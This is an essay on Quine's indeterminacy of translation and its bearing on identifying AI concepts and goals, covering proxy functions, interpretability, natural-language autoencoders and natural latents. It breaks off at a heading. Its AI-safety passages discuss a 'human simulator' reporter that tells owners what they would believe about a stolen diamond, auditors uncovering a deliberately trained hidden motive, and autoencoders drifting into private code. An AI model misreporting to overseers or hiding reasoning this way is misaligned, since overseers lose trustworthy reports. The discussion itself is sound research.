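# Quine's indeterminacy of translation and the case against determinate AI concepts and goals

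## What Quine argued about translation and reference

The indeterminacy of translation is a thesis in the philosophy of language. It holds that two people could translate the same foreign language in incompatible ways that both fit everything its speakers say or would say, and that neither translation would be uniquely right. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine gave the classic statement of the thesis in *Word and Object* (1960). It covers both whole sentences and single terms. Its claim about terms, called the inscrutability of reference, is that nothing fixes which objects a word such as "rabbit" refers to. Writers on artificial intelligence have since used the thesis, or arguments that resemble it, to question whether an AI system has determinate concepts, beliefs or goals, and those uses rely on Quine's premises.

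Quine argued that when several translations fit all the evidence, there is no fact about which one is correct. This is easy to confuse with a milder claim, called underdetermination, that scientific evidence often fits several hypotheses. One of those hypotheses may still be true, even if nobody has found out which and perhaps nobody can.

### The linguist and the rabbit

Quine begins with radical translation, in which a linguist translates an unknown language using only its speakers' behaviour and surroundings, without an interpreter or a related language. The goal is a translation manual, a complete scheme that pairs the sentences of the unknown language with sentences of English. When a rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai", the linguist writes down "Rabbit", or "Lo, a rabbit", as a first guess.

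The linguist cannot test the guess very far just by listening. Suppose the language has one-word sentences that mean "Animal", "White" and "Rabbit". Speakers volunteer one remark at a time, so the linguist would record the three sentences on separate occasions and could not tell that a speaker who said "Rabbit" would also have agreed to "Animal". The linguist therefore has to ask "Gavagai?" in various situations and note whether the speaker assents, dissents or does neither. This requires recognizing assent and dissent, and gestures are a poor guide, since Turkish gestures for yes and no nearly reverse the English ones. Suppose the usual responses are "Evet" and "Yok". The linguist can repeat speakers' own remarks back to them, and if they usually respond "Evet", it probably means yes. The linguist can also answer speakers' remarks with each word in turn and see which leaves them calmer.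 These methods yield a working hypothesis, which the linguist may drop if everything afterwards goes badly.

Such questioning probes what Quine calls stimulus meaning, which consists of the stimulations that would prompt a speaker to assent to a sentence and those that would prompt dissent. By his exact definition, a stimulation σ belongs to the affirmative stimulus meaning of a sentence S if and only if there is a stimulation σ′ such that the speaker would dissent from S if asked just after σ′, and would then assent to S if asked again just after σ. Swapping "assent" and "dissent" gives the negative stimulus meaning. The stimulus meaning is the ordered pair of the two classes, for one speaker at one date, with a limit on how long a stimulation may last. The definition requires a change of verdict because a speaker who knows that someone is away tracking a giraffe will assent to a sentence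 saying so all day, whatever is in view, though none of those sights prompts the assent. Stimulations are patterns of light on the eye, with their equivalents for the other senses, rather than objects such as rabbits, so a good counterfeit rabbit produces the same pattern and the same "Evet".

For some sentences, stimulus meaning is a poor stand-in for meaning. Whether a speaker assents to "Bachelor" on seeing a man's face depends on what the speaker knows about him, so the stimulus meaning varies widely from person to person. The stimulus meaning of "Rabbit" varies less, although local people might recognise a half-seen rabbit by a fly that accompanies rabbits, while a visitor would not. "Red" varies less still. Quine calls a sentence an observation sentence to the degree that its stimulus meaning stays constant across the community. Linguists can translate such sentences by ordinary induction.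 A linguist who equates the sentence "Gavagai" with the sentence "Rabbit" may be wrong, but there is a fact about whether that translation is correct.

### From the sentence to the term

We have no such assurance about the word "gavagai". It may be true of rabbits, but it may instead be true of undetached rabbit parts, such as the ear or foot of a living animal, or of rabbit stages, which are brief slices of a rabbit's life. Whenever a rabbit is in view, some of its parts and one of its stages are too, so all three candidates pass every test of assent and dissent. Pointing does not help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part and a stage.

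Asking about sameness does not settle what "gavagai" refers to, because the linguist must first decide which expression in the language means "is the same as". Suppose the linguist touches a rabbit's ear, then its foot, and asks, "Is this the same gavagai as that?" The speaker answers "Evet" (yes). An ear and a foot are different parts of one rabbit, so the answer seems to rule out "rabbit part" as a translation. But a rival manual can translate the expression the linguist took to mean "is the same as" as "is part of the same rabbit as", and then "Evet" is the correct answer from someone who talks about rabbit parts. If "gavagai" is translated as "rabbit stage", the expression can be translated as "is a stage of the same animal as", and a speaker who says yes on Tuesday about Monday's rabbit is again correct. Questions about number ("one gavagai or two?") meet the same difficulty. The translations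 of plurals, articles, pronouns and the word for identity depend on one another, so a change in one can offset a change in another.

Quine never produced a complete rival manual. He explained that this would take a second full effort of translation for a language that already has one, and he asked readers to reflect on the available data and methods instead. Gareth Evans exploited the gap in a 1975 paper, "Identity and Predication", whose argument Williams (2005), in *The Inscrutability of Reference*, reconstructs. It concerns the way terms combine with predicates. Suppose "gavagai" is true of undetached rabbit parts, and ask what the local word for "white" is true of:

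- If it is true of all and only white things, a brown rabbit with a white foot counts as a white gavagai, since the foot is white and is a rabbit part.
- If it is true of all and only the parts of white rabbits, "white gavagai" comes out right and "white house" comes out wrong.
- If it is true of the parts of anything white, the brown rabbit is back, because its white foot is itself a white thing.

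Williams replies that the rival scheme can let what counts as "white" depend on the topic. When speakers are discussing rabbits, a part counts as white if the whole rabbit has a white outer surface; when they are discussing ears, only the ear matters. This handles Evans's cases but makes the rule complicated. A later example from Jerry Fodor poses a more serious problem. Any part of a rabbit's ear is both a part of a rabbit and a part of an ear, so the parts scheme seems to make "Something is both a rabbit and an ear" true, and speakers would surely dissent from that. Williams concedes that the problem is serious for rabbit parts, which makes the most quoted of Quine's alternatives also the weakest. He finds no equivalent problem for rabbit stages, which worked as well as whole rabbits across a fragment of language with tenses and words for possibility. Evans showed that the candidate schemes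 he tried failed, but he conceded that this could not rule out a better one.

### Remapping every word at once

A more general method uses proxy functions, which don't require a clever translation for each phrase. A proxy function remaps objects one-to-one, changing what every term refers to without changing any sentence's truth value. If it maps some objects to themselves, only some terms change reference. Alexander George (2014), in *Quine's Indeterminacy*, notes that Quine eventually came to regard proxy functions as the most compelling argument for the inscrutability of reference.

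Let D be the set of things a language is about. Let I be its ordinary interpretation, which gives each name an object in D and settles which objects each predicate is true of. Let φ be a one-to-one mapping of D onto itself. Two rules define a new interpretation J:

- For every name c, J(c) = φ(I(c)).
- For every predicate P with n places, P is true of φ(x₁), …, φ(xₙ) under J exactly when P is true of x₁, …, xₙ under I.

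A simple sentence P(c₁, …, cₙ) is true under J exactly when P is true, under J, of φ(I(c₁)), …, φ(I(cₙ)). By the second rule, that happens exactly when P is true, under I, of I(c₁), …, I(cₙ), which is the condition for the sentence to be true under I. The changes to the names and predicates therefore cancel out. Compound sentences keep their truth values too, because "not", "and" and "or" depend only on the truth values of the sentences they govern. So do sentences with "some" and "every", because φ only permutes D. If x makes "Something is P" true under I, then φ(x) makes it true under J, and vice versa.

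A world of three animals illustrates the cancellation. Flora is a white rabbit, Rufus a red fox and Olive a white owl. Under I, each name refers to its bearer, "is a rabbit" is true of Flora alone, and "is white" is true of Flora and Olive. Let φ send Flora to Rufus, Rufus to Olive and Olive to Flora. Under J, "Flora" then refers to Rufus, "Rufus" to Olive and "Olive" to Flora. "Is a rabbit" is true of Rufus alone, and "is white" is true of Rufus and Flora.

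| Sentence | Condition under I | Condition under J | Truth value under both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flora is a rabbit | Flora is in {Flora} | Rufus is in {Rufus} | True |
| Rufus is a rabbit | Rufus is in {Flora} | Olive is in {Rufus} | False |
| Olive is a rabbit | Olive is in {Flora} | Flora is in {Rufus} | False |
| Flora is white | Flora is in {Flora, Olive} | Rufus is in {Rufus, Flora} | True |
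| Rufus is white | Rufus is in {Flora, Olive} | Olive is in {Rufus, Flora} | False |
| Olive is white | Olive is in {Flora, Olive} | Flora is in {Rufus, Flora} | True |

General sentences also keep their truth values. "Every rabbit is white" is true under I because of Flora and under J because of Rufus. "Everything is white" is false under I because of Rufus and under J because of Olive. Under J, "white" is true of a red fox and false of a white owl, yet no sentence in the language changes its truth value.

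Speakers respond to sentences in changing circumstances, so a match in actual truth values would not guarantee a match in behaviour. Williams addresses this by proving that reinterpreting words can preserve each sentence's truth value in every circumstance, even in a much richer language that includes tense, possibility and words like "I" and "now".

The mathematics is secure, but inferring inscrutability from it requires the further premise that the only requirement on an assignment of referents is that it make whole sentences come out right. Nick Bostrom (1995), in *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy*, objects that nobody has established this premise and that some criteria of correctness may apply directly to words. David Lewis's appeal to natural properties offers one such criterion, and a causal link between a word and its object would be another. A causal requirement would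 presumably stop the name "Flora" from referring to a fox. It would do much less to separate rabbits from rabbit stages because, as Williams points out, it is hard to find a causal relation that holds for one and not the other.

### The argument about whole sentences

Proxy functions preserve the truth values of sentences, so they cannot show that the translation of whole sentences is indeterminate. Quine also argued for this stronger claim. He held that rival manuals could translate one foreign sentence into English sentences with opposite truth values, provided that no stimulation would prompt assent to either. In a 1970 paper he described this argument as pressing the doctrine "from above" and the rabbit examples as pressing it "from below".

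The argument starts from holism about evidence. A hypothesis yields predictions only when combined with other parts of the theory and with assumptions about the instruments and the conditions of the experiment. When a prediction fails, a scientist can give up the hypothesis or keep it and revise something else, and different revisions produce different theories that fit the same observations. Quine concluded that more than one theory of the world would fit even all possible observations.

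Imagined cases of translating a foreign community's physics illustrate the problem. Stimulus meaning settles how a linguist who believes theory A should translate the observation sentences. If theory B agrees with A on all of these sentences but differs on theoretical matters, a translation manual that credits the foreigners with A and one that credits them with B fit the observation sentences equally well. The linguist can adopt either manual while continuing to believe A. Quine's example of a sentence far from observation is "Neutrinos lack mass". Translating it into the jungle language would require coining words or stretching the use of existing ones, and there is no linguistically neutral meaning to check the result against.

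Bostrom doubts that the conclusion follows, even for someone who accepts underdetermination in physics (which is controversial). Theories A and B may reach the same predictions through different internal structures, and those structures may be reflected in how the foreigners connect their theoretical sentences with one another. Psychology may also make one set of beliefs more plausible than the other. Donald Davidson and Lewis built this consideration into what they called radical interpretation.

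### Why there is no fact to find

If two translation manuals fit the same evidence, that alone shows only that the evidence underdetermines translation. Quine uses two further premises to conclude that translation is indeterminate. The first is that behaviour exhausts both the evidence for meaning and the facts about it. People learn language from others through publicly observable cues, so Quine concluded that meaning contains nothing an observer couldn't learn from speakers' overt behaviour. The second premise is physicalism, which *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treats as the view that either the physical facts determine the facts about a subject or there are no facts about it.

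Physicalism alone would allow facts about the brain to decide between translation manuals, since facts about neurons are physical facts. The premise about behaviour rules them out. Quine placed stimulations at the surface of the eye and declined to look deeper into the head because he thought the linguist is after socially taught usage, not one person's wiring. He granted that a bilingual speaker's way of matching sentences might be somewhere in the nerves. But he replied that another bilingual could match them in an incompatible way and still have the same speech dispositions within each language, differing only when asked to translate. A reader who thinks that internal wiring bears on meaning can accept physicalism and still reject Quine's conclusion.

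Given both premises, translation differs from physics. Two theories of the electron might fit every possible observation, but a physicist who adopts one of them thereby has an answer to questions about electrons. Adopting a complete theory of nature, down to the position of every particle, would not settle which of two translation manuals is right, because both could still fit. George explains why Quine saw no room for a hidden fact that would settle it. For Quine, to say that "gavagai" refers to rabbits is only to opt for a manual that pairs "gavagai" with "rabbit". He did not think of reference as a natural relation between a word and some animals that, like fatherhood, holds whether or not anyone can detect it. So if a different manual does equally well, there is no further fact about which one is correct.

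John Searle and others find this absurd, because it seems to imply that people do not know what they themselves mean. On George's reading, Quine escapes the paradox by treating questions about another person's words as questions about translation, which can have several correct answers. Within one's own language, "'rabbit' refers to rabbits" is trivially true, and nobody can ask what "rabbit" refers to without using some language.

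### Three challenges

Noam Chomsky objected in 1968 that Quine had found only ordinary underdetermination. Any body of data fits several theories, in linguistics as in physics, he argued, and nobody infers from this that there is no fact of the matter about tables and trees. Quine replied in the same year that Chomsky had missed the distinction between underdetermination and indeterminacy. Translation shares the uncertainty of every science, he said, but it also remains unsettled after we have chosen a theory of nature. This reply answers the charge of confusion but does not show that the additional indeterminacy exists. Robert Kirk raises a strong objection here, reported in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If matches in stimulus meaning are the only facts about translation, and they fail to single out one manual, then translation is already indeterminate and underdetermination in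 physics contributes nothing. If there are other facts, underdetermination in physics does not produce indeterminacy. Quine's answer to Chomsky therefore depends on the premise about behaviour.

George attacks the description of that behaviour. Stimulus meaning depends on assent and dissent, so Quine needs an account of what makes a noise or gesture an assent. Inner agreement is not publicly observable. Muscle activity usually isn't either, and it can differ between speakers. If assent is whatever a correct manual translates as "Yes", the account is circular, because a manual was supposed to be correct because it fit the facts about assent. This matters because G. J. Massey did construct complete rival manuals, including one on which a speaker who seems to assert a sentence is really denying its negation. Bostrom dismisses them because he thinks assent and dissent are reasonably well anchored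 in physical facts. Quine needs them to be anchored in this way too, and George argues that he never showed how they are.

Bostrom proposes that indeterminacy comes in degrees, along two scales. The first is how much of a language it affects, from only the most theoretical sentences to everyday ones as well. The second is how far people would have to change their notion of meaning to get rid of it. They were only somewhat confused about meaning if a small repair would be enough, such as treating a few expressions as ambiguous, but the ordinary notion has failed if they would have to relativise meaning to a translation manual. Bostrom suggests that a language as small as a young child's has no room for the compensating adjustments that a rival manual needs, and that such room appears only as the language grows.

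Indeterminacy has degrees, which is a good objection to treating it as all or nothing. Bostrom also thinks the degree is modest at worst, but he offers this as an opinion, without an argument that measures it. He doesn't think anyone has proved that the degree is zero. Kirk tried to prove this by building a whole language in small steps from a two-year-old's vocabulary of about 200 expressions and arguing that no step introduces indeterminacy. Bostrom replies that a child can explain a new theoretical word in the old vocabulary but cannot define it there, and an explanation leaves the hearer free to form a different conception of the word.

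## Translating an AI's internal concepts into human ones

Quine's linguist can observe only speech and its surroundings. Someone who studies a neural network can read and change every number inside it, but still has to work out which of those numbers, if any, stand for rabbits. An AI's ontology is the set of variables or concepts it uses to model the world. In AI safety research, ontology identification is the task of finding what in that ontology corresponds to a given human concept.

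### The diamond maximiser and the two reporters

The usual example is an imaginary machine whose only goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond seems easy to define, since it consists of carbon atoms that each bond to four other carbon atoms. Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not about atomic nuclei, and the machine's model of the world represents each carbon atom as a type-6 object with a list of the atoms it bonds to. The programmers can then have the machine count the type-6 objects whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 objects.

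The definition fails when the machine learns nuclear physics, because a model built from protons, neutrons and electrons contains no type-6 objects. Chemists who made the same discovery would conclude that a carbon atom had been a nucleus with six protons all along, and keep counting carbon atoms. The machine needs a rule for translating the old concept into the new model. Restricting the machine to atomic models does not help, because it would then explain quantum experiments by supposing that a giant computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics, and it would try to make diamond in the universe outside that computer.

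Some cases also require a decision. Carbon-14 has six protons and forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon, but it has two extra neutrons. Programmers who had never heard of neutrons could not have meant to include or exclude it.

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, gave the problem a more practical form in its 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. An AI guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the cameras will show. If a thief put a picture of the diamond in front of a camera, the AI might predict reassuring footage even though, in its model of the world, the diamond is gone. The owners therefore train a reporter, an additional component that answers questions about the vault by reading the AI's internal activity. They can grade its answers only in situations that they understand themselves, and two very different reporters would get full marks:

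- A direct translator finds what the AI's model contains about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
- A human simulator works out what a person watching the footage would believe and gives that as the answer.

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers wherever people judge correctly. If a thief takes the diamond and fakes the footage, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is still there.

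This is mostly ordinary underdetermination, because the owners' training data fit both reporters. The reporters carry out different computations, and since the diamond is either in the vault or not, one of their two answers is false. Quine's rival translations would still fit even if all the facts were known. One translator might take a variable in the AI's model to stand for the diamond, while another took it to stand for the diamond's undetached parts. They would always agree on whether the vault was empty, so the owners would have no reason to care which translation they had.

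In a harder, intermediate case, the thief replaces the diamond one atom at a time. The AI's ontology might contain nothing that corresponds to "the same diamond", and two translators could both be faithful to the AI's model and still disagree about whether the diamond was there. As with carbon-14, there might be no answer until the owners said more about what they wanted.

### Quine by name

None of this depends on Quine, but some writers on AI appeal to him. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue that people and AI systems need to share concepts before anyone can give an AI human values. They retell the gavagai story and conclude that ChatGPT's fluent English does not show that its words mean what ours do. They argue that mutual understanding should rest on a shared conceptual structure instead. One of their examples of a mismatch is an image classifier that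 learned to apply the label "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf photographs.

That example is much easier to deal with than Quine's. The first photographs of wolves on grass and of snow without wolves would expose the classifier's mistake, whereas "undetached rabbit part" survives every such test. The proposed remedy also needs somebody to match a structure inside the AI with a structure in people, which is another act of translation. Rane and colleagues set a concrete goal for the field, which is communication with AI systems that is functionally equivalent to communication among humans. Rival manuals that fit all of a speaker's behaviour would preserve that equivalence, so researchers could reach the goal without settling what an AI's words refer to. (The paper also discusses "Quinian bootstrapping", the psychologist Susan Carey's theory that children first learn words as placeholders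 and fill them with meaning later. It does not concern indeterminacy.)

An online essay on AI alignment as a translation problem originally included a paragraph on the indeterminacy of translation. The essay proposed that a person and an AI exchange symbols until they share a model of whatever they want to control, with each checking that the resulting plan looks good by its own standards. A reader objected that Quine's argument sounded absolute and made no difference to anyone's outward behaviour, while the essay treated translation as something that could be more or less difficult. The author agreed and removed the paragraph, replying that the argument was irrefutable in the same way as solipsism and added only the obvious point that nobody can be completely certain an AI is safe.

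The reader was right about behaviour, at least as far as reference goes, since a proxy function doesn't change any sentence's truth value. The comparison with solipsism is less apt, because the solipsist thinks there is a fact about whether other minds exist and worries that we cannot discover it, whereas Quine thought that once two manuals fit all the behaviour, there was no further fact about which one was correct.

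### Armstrong's reply

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has argued that "gavagai" poses no real empirical problem. He gives the name G to the symbol in the speaker's brain that becomes active when the speaker says the word, and treats it as a variable that an observer can compare with events in the world. The word could mean "A rabbit is there" or "A storm is coming tonight", which superstitious speakers might infer from seeing a rabbit. With enough observations, G will predict one of these better than the other, so an observer can test the two translations against each other. Armstrong cites Bostrom's view that indeterminacy is a matter of degree.

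Armstrong then turns to a third sentence, u, which reports the presence of an undetached rabbit part. Observers may never find a case in which only one of r and u is true, and he answers that G is a symbol for both. He counts the two as synonymous if no experiment can separate them in any environment the speaker would typically experience. An observer might separate them by showing the speaker something far outside that environment, but nobody could then be sure whether G had meant one of them all along or the speaker had just extended the concept to a new case.

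Finally, Armstrong suggests looking at the speaker's other internal variables. There may be variables P for "part of an animal" and U for "undetached", and an observer can check whether they are active when G is. If they are, that is presumably some evidence for translating G as "undetached rabbit part". He adds that such checks show how the speaker's concepts connect with one another but do not change the connection between G and the outside world.

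Armstrong's test rules out "storm" as a translation of "gavagai". Quine would have ruled it out too, because a speaker who meant "storm" would assent on seeing dark clouds with no rabbit in sight. On rabbit parts, Armstrong concedes most of what Quine wanted, because calling r and u synonymous still leaves open whether "gavagai" is true of rabbits or of their parts. Armstrong holds that no one needs to worry about this question because no experiment bears on it.

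Quine declined to consider evidence like the variables P and U, but someone who rejects his premise about behaviour can use it. They must first identify P as the variable for parts, though, and a rival scheme could reinterpret P along with G. Activity is also an uncertain guide to meaning, because a person who notices a rabbit's ear may well think about parts and still mean rabbits by "rabbit".

Armstrong's standard of synonymy is also too loose for the vault example. If the typical environment is the range of situations in which the owners can grade answers, the direct translator and the human simulator always give the same answers within it, so their answers would count as synonymous. But the owners most need the right answer in situations outside that range, which the standard ignores.

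### Does a network have only one explanation?

Armstrong's last suggestion depends on being able to say what the parts of a network do. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find human-understandable algorithms inside networks. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether the field's standards pick out a single explanation. They used networks small enough to search exhaustively for rival explanations.

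Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Different algorithms can do this. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks for "the first without the second" and "the second without the first", and accepts either. Méloux and colleagues searched for explanations from two directions:

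- Starting from the network, they looked for circuits, which are subsets of its neurons and connections, that compute XOR perfectly on their own. They found 85. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, and found an average of 535.8 consistent readings per circuit, or about 45,500 in all.
- Starting from an algorithm, they looked for groups of neurons that could play the part of its intermediate steps. They tested each match by changing the state of those neurons and checking that the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

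The number of explanations rose steeply with network size. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median went from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started from algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match with an algorithm. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

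These counts exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, because Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible even if they describe the same algorithm and differ only in which neurons they assign it to. The networks are also tiny, and such a search would be infeasible on a large language model.

It is also unclear whether the extra explanations would survive stricter tests. A circuit that computes XOR in isolation may contribute little when the whole network runs. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all the network's states and to give a causal reason for leaving out any component. If only one explanation passed, weak standards would be the source of the present underdetermination. If several passed every test anyone could devise, no undiscovered physical fact could decide between them, because researchers already know every connection in the network.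 That would be much closer to what Quine described, but the experiments do not show it. Méloux and colleagues add that researchers who only want to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines the test of whether a network implements a given algorithm. Suppose a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and must name the recipient, Juana. One algorithm records whether the names follow the pattern ABAB or ABBA and uses the pattern to choose the final name. To test whether the model works this way, researchers run it on two sentences. They take the part of its internal state that supposedly stores the first sentence's pattern and insert it into the run on the second. The model passes if its answer changes as the algorithm predicts.

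A network may spread the pattern over many neurons. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, a one-to-one function that re-expresses the internal state in new coordinates. They make the swap in those coordinates and then convert back. Most studies allow only linear maps, which in these experiments amount to rotating or reflecting the coordinates. Sutter and colleagues prove that without such a limit any algorithm matches any network, given five assumptions:

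- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different internal states, in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some internal state that leads to it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network gives the right answers on the task that the algorithm performs.

The result depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. If no two inputs share an internal state, the state still contains all the information about the input, and a complicated enough map can extract whatever part the algorithm uses. After the swap, the map can supply a state from which the rest of the network produces the required answer.

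Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps on Pythia, a family of open language models, using versions with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The 31-million and 70-million versions never learned to complete sentences like the one about the mango. The researchers could still align the algorithm with models of every size, and the match was perfect for models with random weights, which had learned nothing. In the largest model, an eight-layer non-linear map gave a near-perfect match at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the skill around step 3,000. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model.

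An alignment map resembles a proxy function because both use a one-to-one remapping that lets rival interpretations fit the same system. But any one-to-one mapping of objects yields a proxy function, whereas researchers have to train an alignment map for a particular algorithm. When the map fits that algorithm to a random network, the map must be performing computation that the network has not learned. One remedy is to keep the map simple, and linear maps do separate trained models from random ones. However, there is evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

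How complex a map must be to produce a match is still a fact about the network, though. As training went on, maps with only one or two layers became sufficient for the largest model. An observer may not be able to say outright that the model uses the algorithm, but can say that training made the model's states much easier to translate into the algorithm's. This difference of degree fits Bostrom's picture better than Quine's.

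The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data. Sutter and colleagues describe the map as a form of extreme overfitting. Their trained maps did work on examples held back from training. But in a separate task, checking whether pairs of inputs were equal, one candidate algorithm stayed at about 50% accuracy with every kind of map, apparently because the maps were not powerful enough.

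In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, proposes as a working hypothesis that a network's own neurons are its natural units, which would be a reason to do without elaborate maps. After ordinary improvements to the design of an early image model, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. If this holds widely, researchers have a good argument for reading neurons directly, and the freedom that Sutter and colleagues exploit disappears. The XOR result would remain, because the circuit search in that experiment already read neurons one at a time.

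### Turning internal activity into text

Researchers are interpreting models without first finding a unique explanation of them. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-standing aim of fully understanding networks' mechanisms and now favours research that could help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. Lindsey explains that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and that more capable models may do more of their thinking without writing it down.

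One way to study a model's concepts is to turn its internal activity into English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model to do this. One copy receives a snapshot of the original model's activity, as a long list of numbers, and writes a description. The other tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction.

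That reward doesn't require the description to make sense to people. A private code would earn just as much reward if the second copy could decode it, and in some early runs the text became gibberish while reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevented this by first training both copies on ordinary summaries of text. Many translation schemes would satisfy the reward alone, and the initial training steers the system towards one that people can read.

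The descriptions do seem to work through their ordinary meaning, since paraphrasing them or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse. Researchers can also edit them to change what the model writes. When Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet about someone who grabs a carrot, the description of its activity at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced the rabbit and related words in the description with a mouse and words to match, converted both versions back into numbers, and added the difference to the model's activity. The change succeeded about half the time, and the second line then usually ended in "mouse" or "house". This is good evidence that the activity had to do with rabbits and not mice. It does not distinguish rabbits from rabbit stages, and writing the couplet does not require that distinction.

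The method has also helped AI auditors find a motive that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors that used the descriptions identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, without access to the training data that had produced it. Auditors without the descriptions succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

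*LatentQA* instead trains a model on questions and answers about internal activity. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues object that this requires examples in which people already know what the activity encodes. The vault's owners face the same difficulty when they grade a reporter. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' own method needs no such answers during training, but its descriptions often make false claims about the text a model has read, and the rate of false claims did not fall as training went on. Researchers can catch those errors by looking at the text, but they have no comparable record of the model's reasoning. They therefore trust general themes more than details, look for claims that recur from one word to the next, and try to confirm important findings by other methods.

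## Whether different minds converge on the same concepts

Translating an AI's concepts would be much easier if they already matched human ones. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed that they largely will. According to his natural abstraction hypothesis, as stated in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, the information about a system that matters far away is, for most systems, much smaller than a full description. For example, someone watching a rabbit from across a field can predict a lot from its position and speed, without knowing where each hair is. Under the hypothesis, people's ordinary high-level concepts are summaries of this kind, and a wide range of minds will learn approximately the same ones.

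Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, support the idea by observing that children learn new words from a handful of examples. They conclude that children must do nearly all the work of finding candidate meanings before they hear the word. For example, 20 black or white pixels can form 2²⁰ pictures, or about a million. If "rabbit" could apply to any selection of those pictures, it would have 2 to the power of about a million possible meanings. Each labelled example settles only whether the word applies to that one picture, so a child with no prior expectations would need to see every picture labelled. Children manage with a few, so they must favour a small number of candidate meanings, and adults must favour the same ones.

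This is a good argument that people share candidate concepts. But people also have the same kind of brain and grow up among other people, so the argument doesn't show that the world itself would lead a very different mind to those concepts.

### What a natural latent is

A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain what it observes without observing it directly. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent Λ natural over two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, if it meets two conditions:

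- **Mediation:** the parts are independent given Λ, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ). Whatever one part reveals about the other goes through Λ.
- **Redundancy:** either part is enough to recover Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium comes close to meeting both conditions. Measuring any sizeable region is enough to find it, and once it is known, the molecules in one region give almost no further information about those in a distant region.

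Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 2,000 times and splits the flips into two halves. An observer who sees 700 heads in the first half will expect about 700 in the second. If the observer already knew that the coin lands heads 70% of the time, they would learn nothing about the second half from the first. The bias therefore meets the mediation condition exactly. It meets the redundancy condition approximately, because an observer can estimate the bias from either half to within about three percentage points.

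A cruder variable is which side came up more often in the first half. An observer can usually infer this from the second half too, unless the coin is nearly fair. But the variable does not mediate between the halves, because someone who knows only that heads came up more often can still learn a lot about the second half from whether the first half had 550 heads or 950.

The example illustrates the theorem behind Wentworth and Lorell's main result: any variable that mediates between the parts determines any variable that can be worked out from each part alone. This is because the parts can share information only through the mediator. An observer who knows the coin's bias should therefore be able to work out which side led, and nearly can. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, an observer who has seen only the second half has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side led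 in the first, compared with one bit for a fair coin toss. By the theorem, an observer who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side led.

### Translation between Alice and Bob

The main result concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who each have a model of the same parts of the world. It assumes that:

- they divide what they observe into the same two parts;
- they assign the same probabilities to everything they might observe there;
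- each agent's latent mediates between the parts.

Alice wants a guarantee that anyone who knows Bob's latent can calculate hers, whatever latent Bob uses. Wentworth and Lorell prove that she has this guarantee if and only if her latent is natural. If it is natural, each part determines it, so Bob's mediator must too. Conversely, Bob could use either the whole first part or the whole second part as his latent, since each trivially mediates. Alice's latent therefore has to be a function of each part alone, which is the redundancy condition. If Alice and Bob both use natural latents, each can calculate the other's.

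Wentworth and Lorell present their work as a response to the problem that models with very different internal structures can make identical predictions. They credit Quine with popularising this indeterminacy, citing his 1975 paper on empirically equivalent theories of the world rather than *Word and Object*. This problem is close to underdetermination, and their theorem makes real progress on it by showing that Bob's model can look nothing like Alice's and still contain everything she needs to recover her variable.

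The guarantee tolerates small errors in mediation and redundancy, but the proof assumes that Alice and Bob make exactly the same predictions, which a person and a much more capable AI would not. Some systems have no natural latent. Even when one exists, Alice and Bob must still work out which words go with which latents. The theorem also does not show that minds will use natural latents, so it does not prove the natural abstraction hypothesis. Wentworth and Lorell argue intuitively that a system with limited capacity will often end up representing a natural latent, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that carries everything one part reveals about the other.

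The vault with the diamond is a hard case. If thieves rarely fake the footage, it may be reliable enough for the diamond's presence to count as an approximate natural latent, but the footage would be wrong in exactly the cases the owners worry about.

### One variable, several referents

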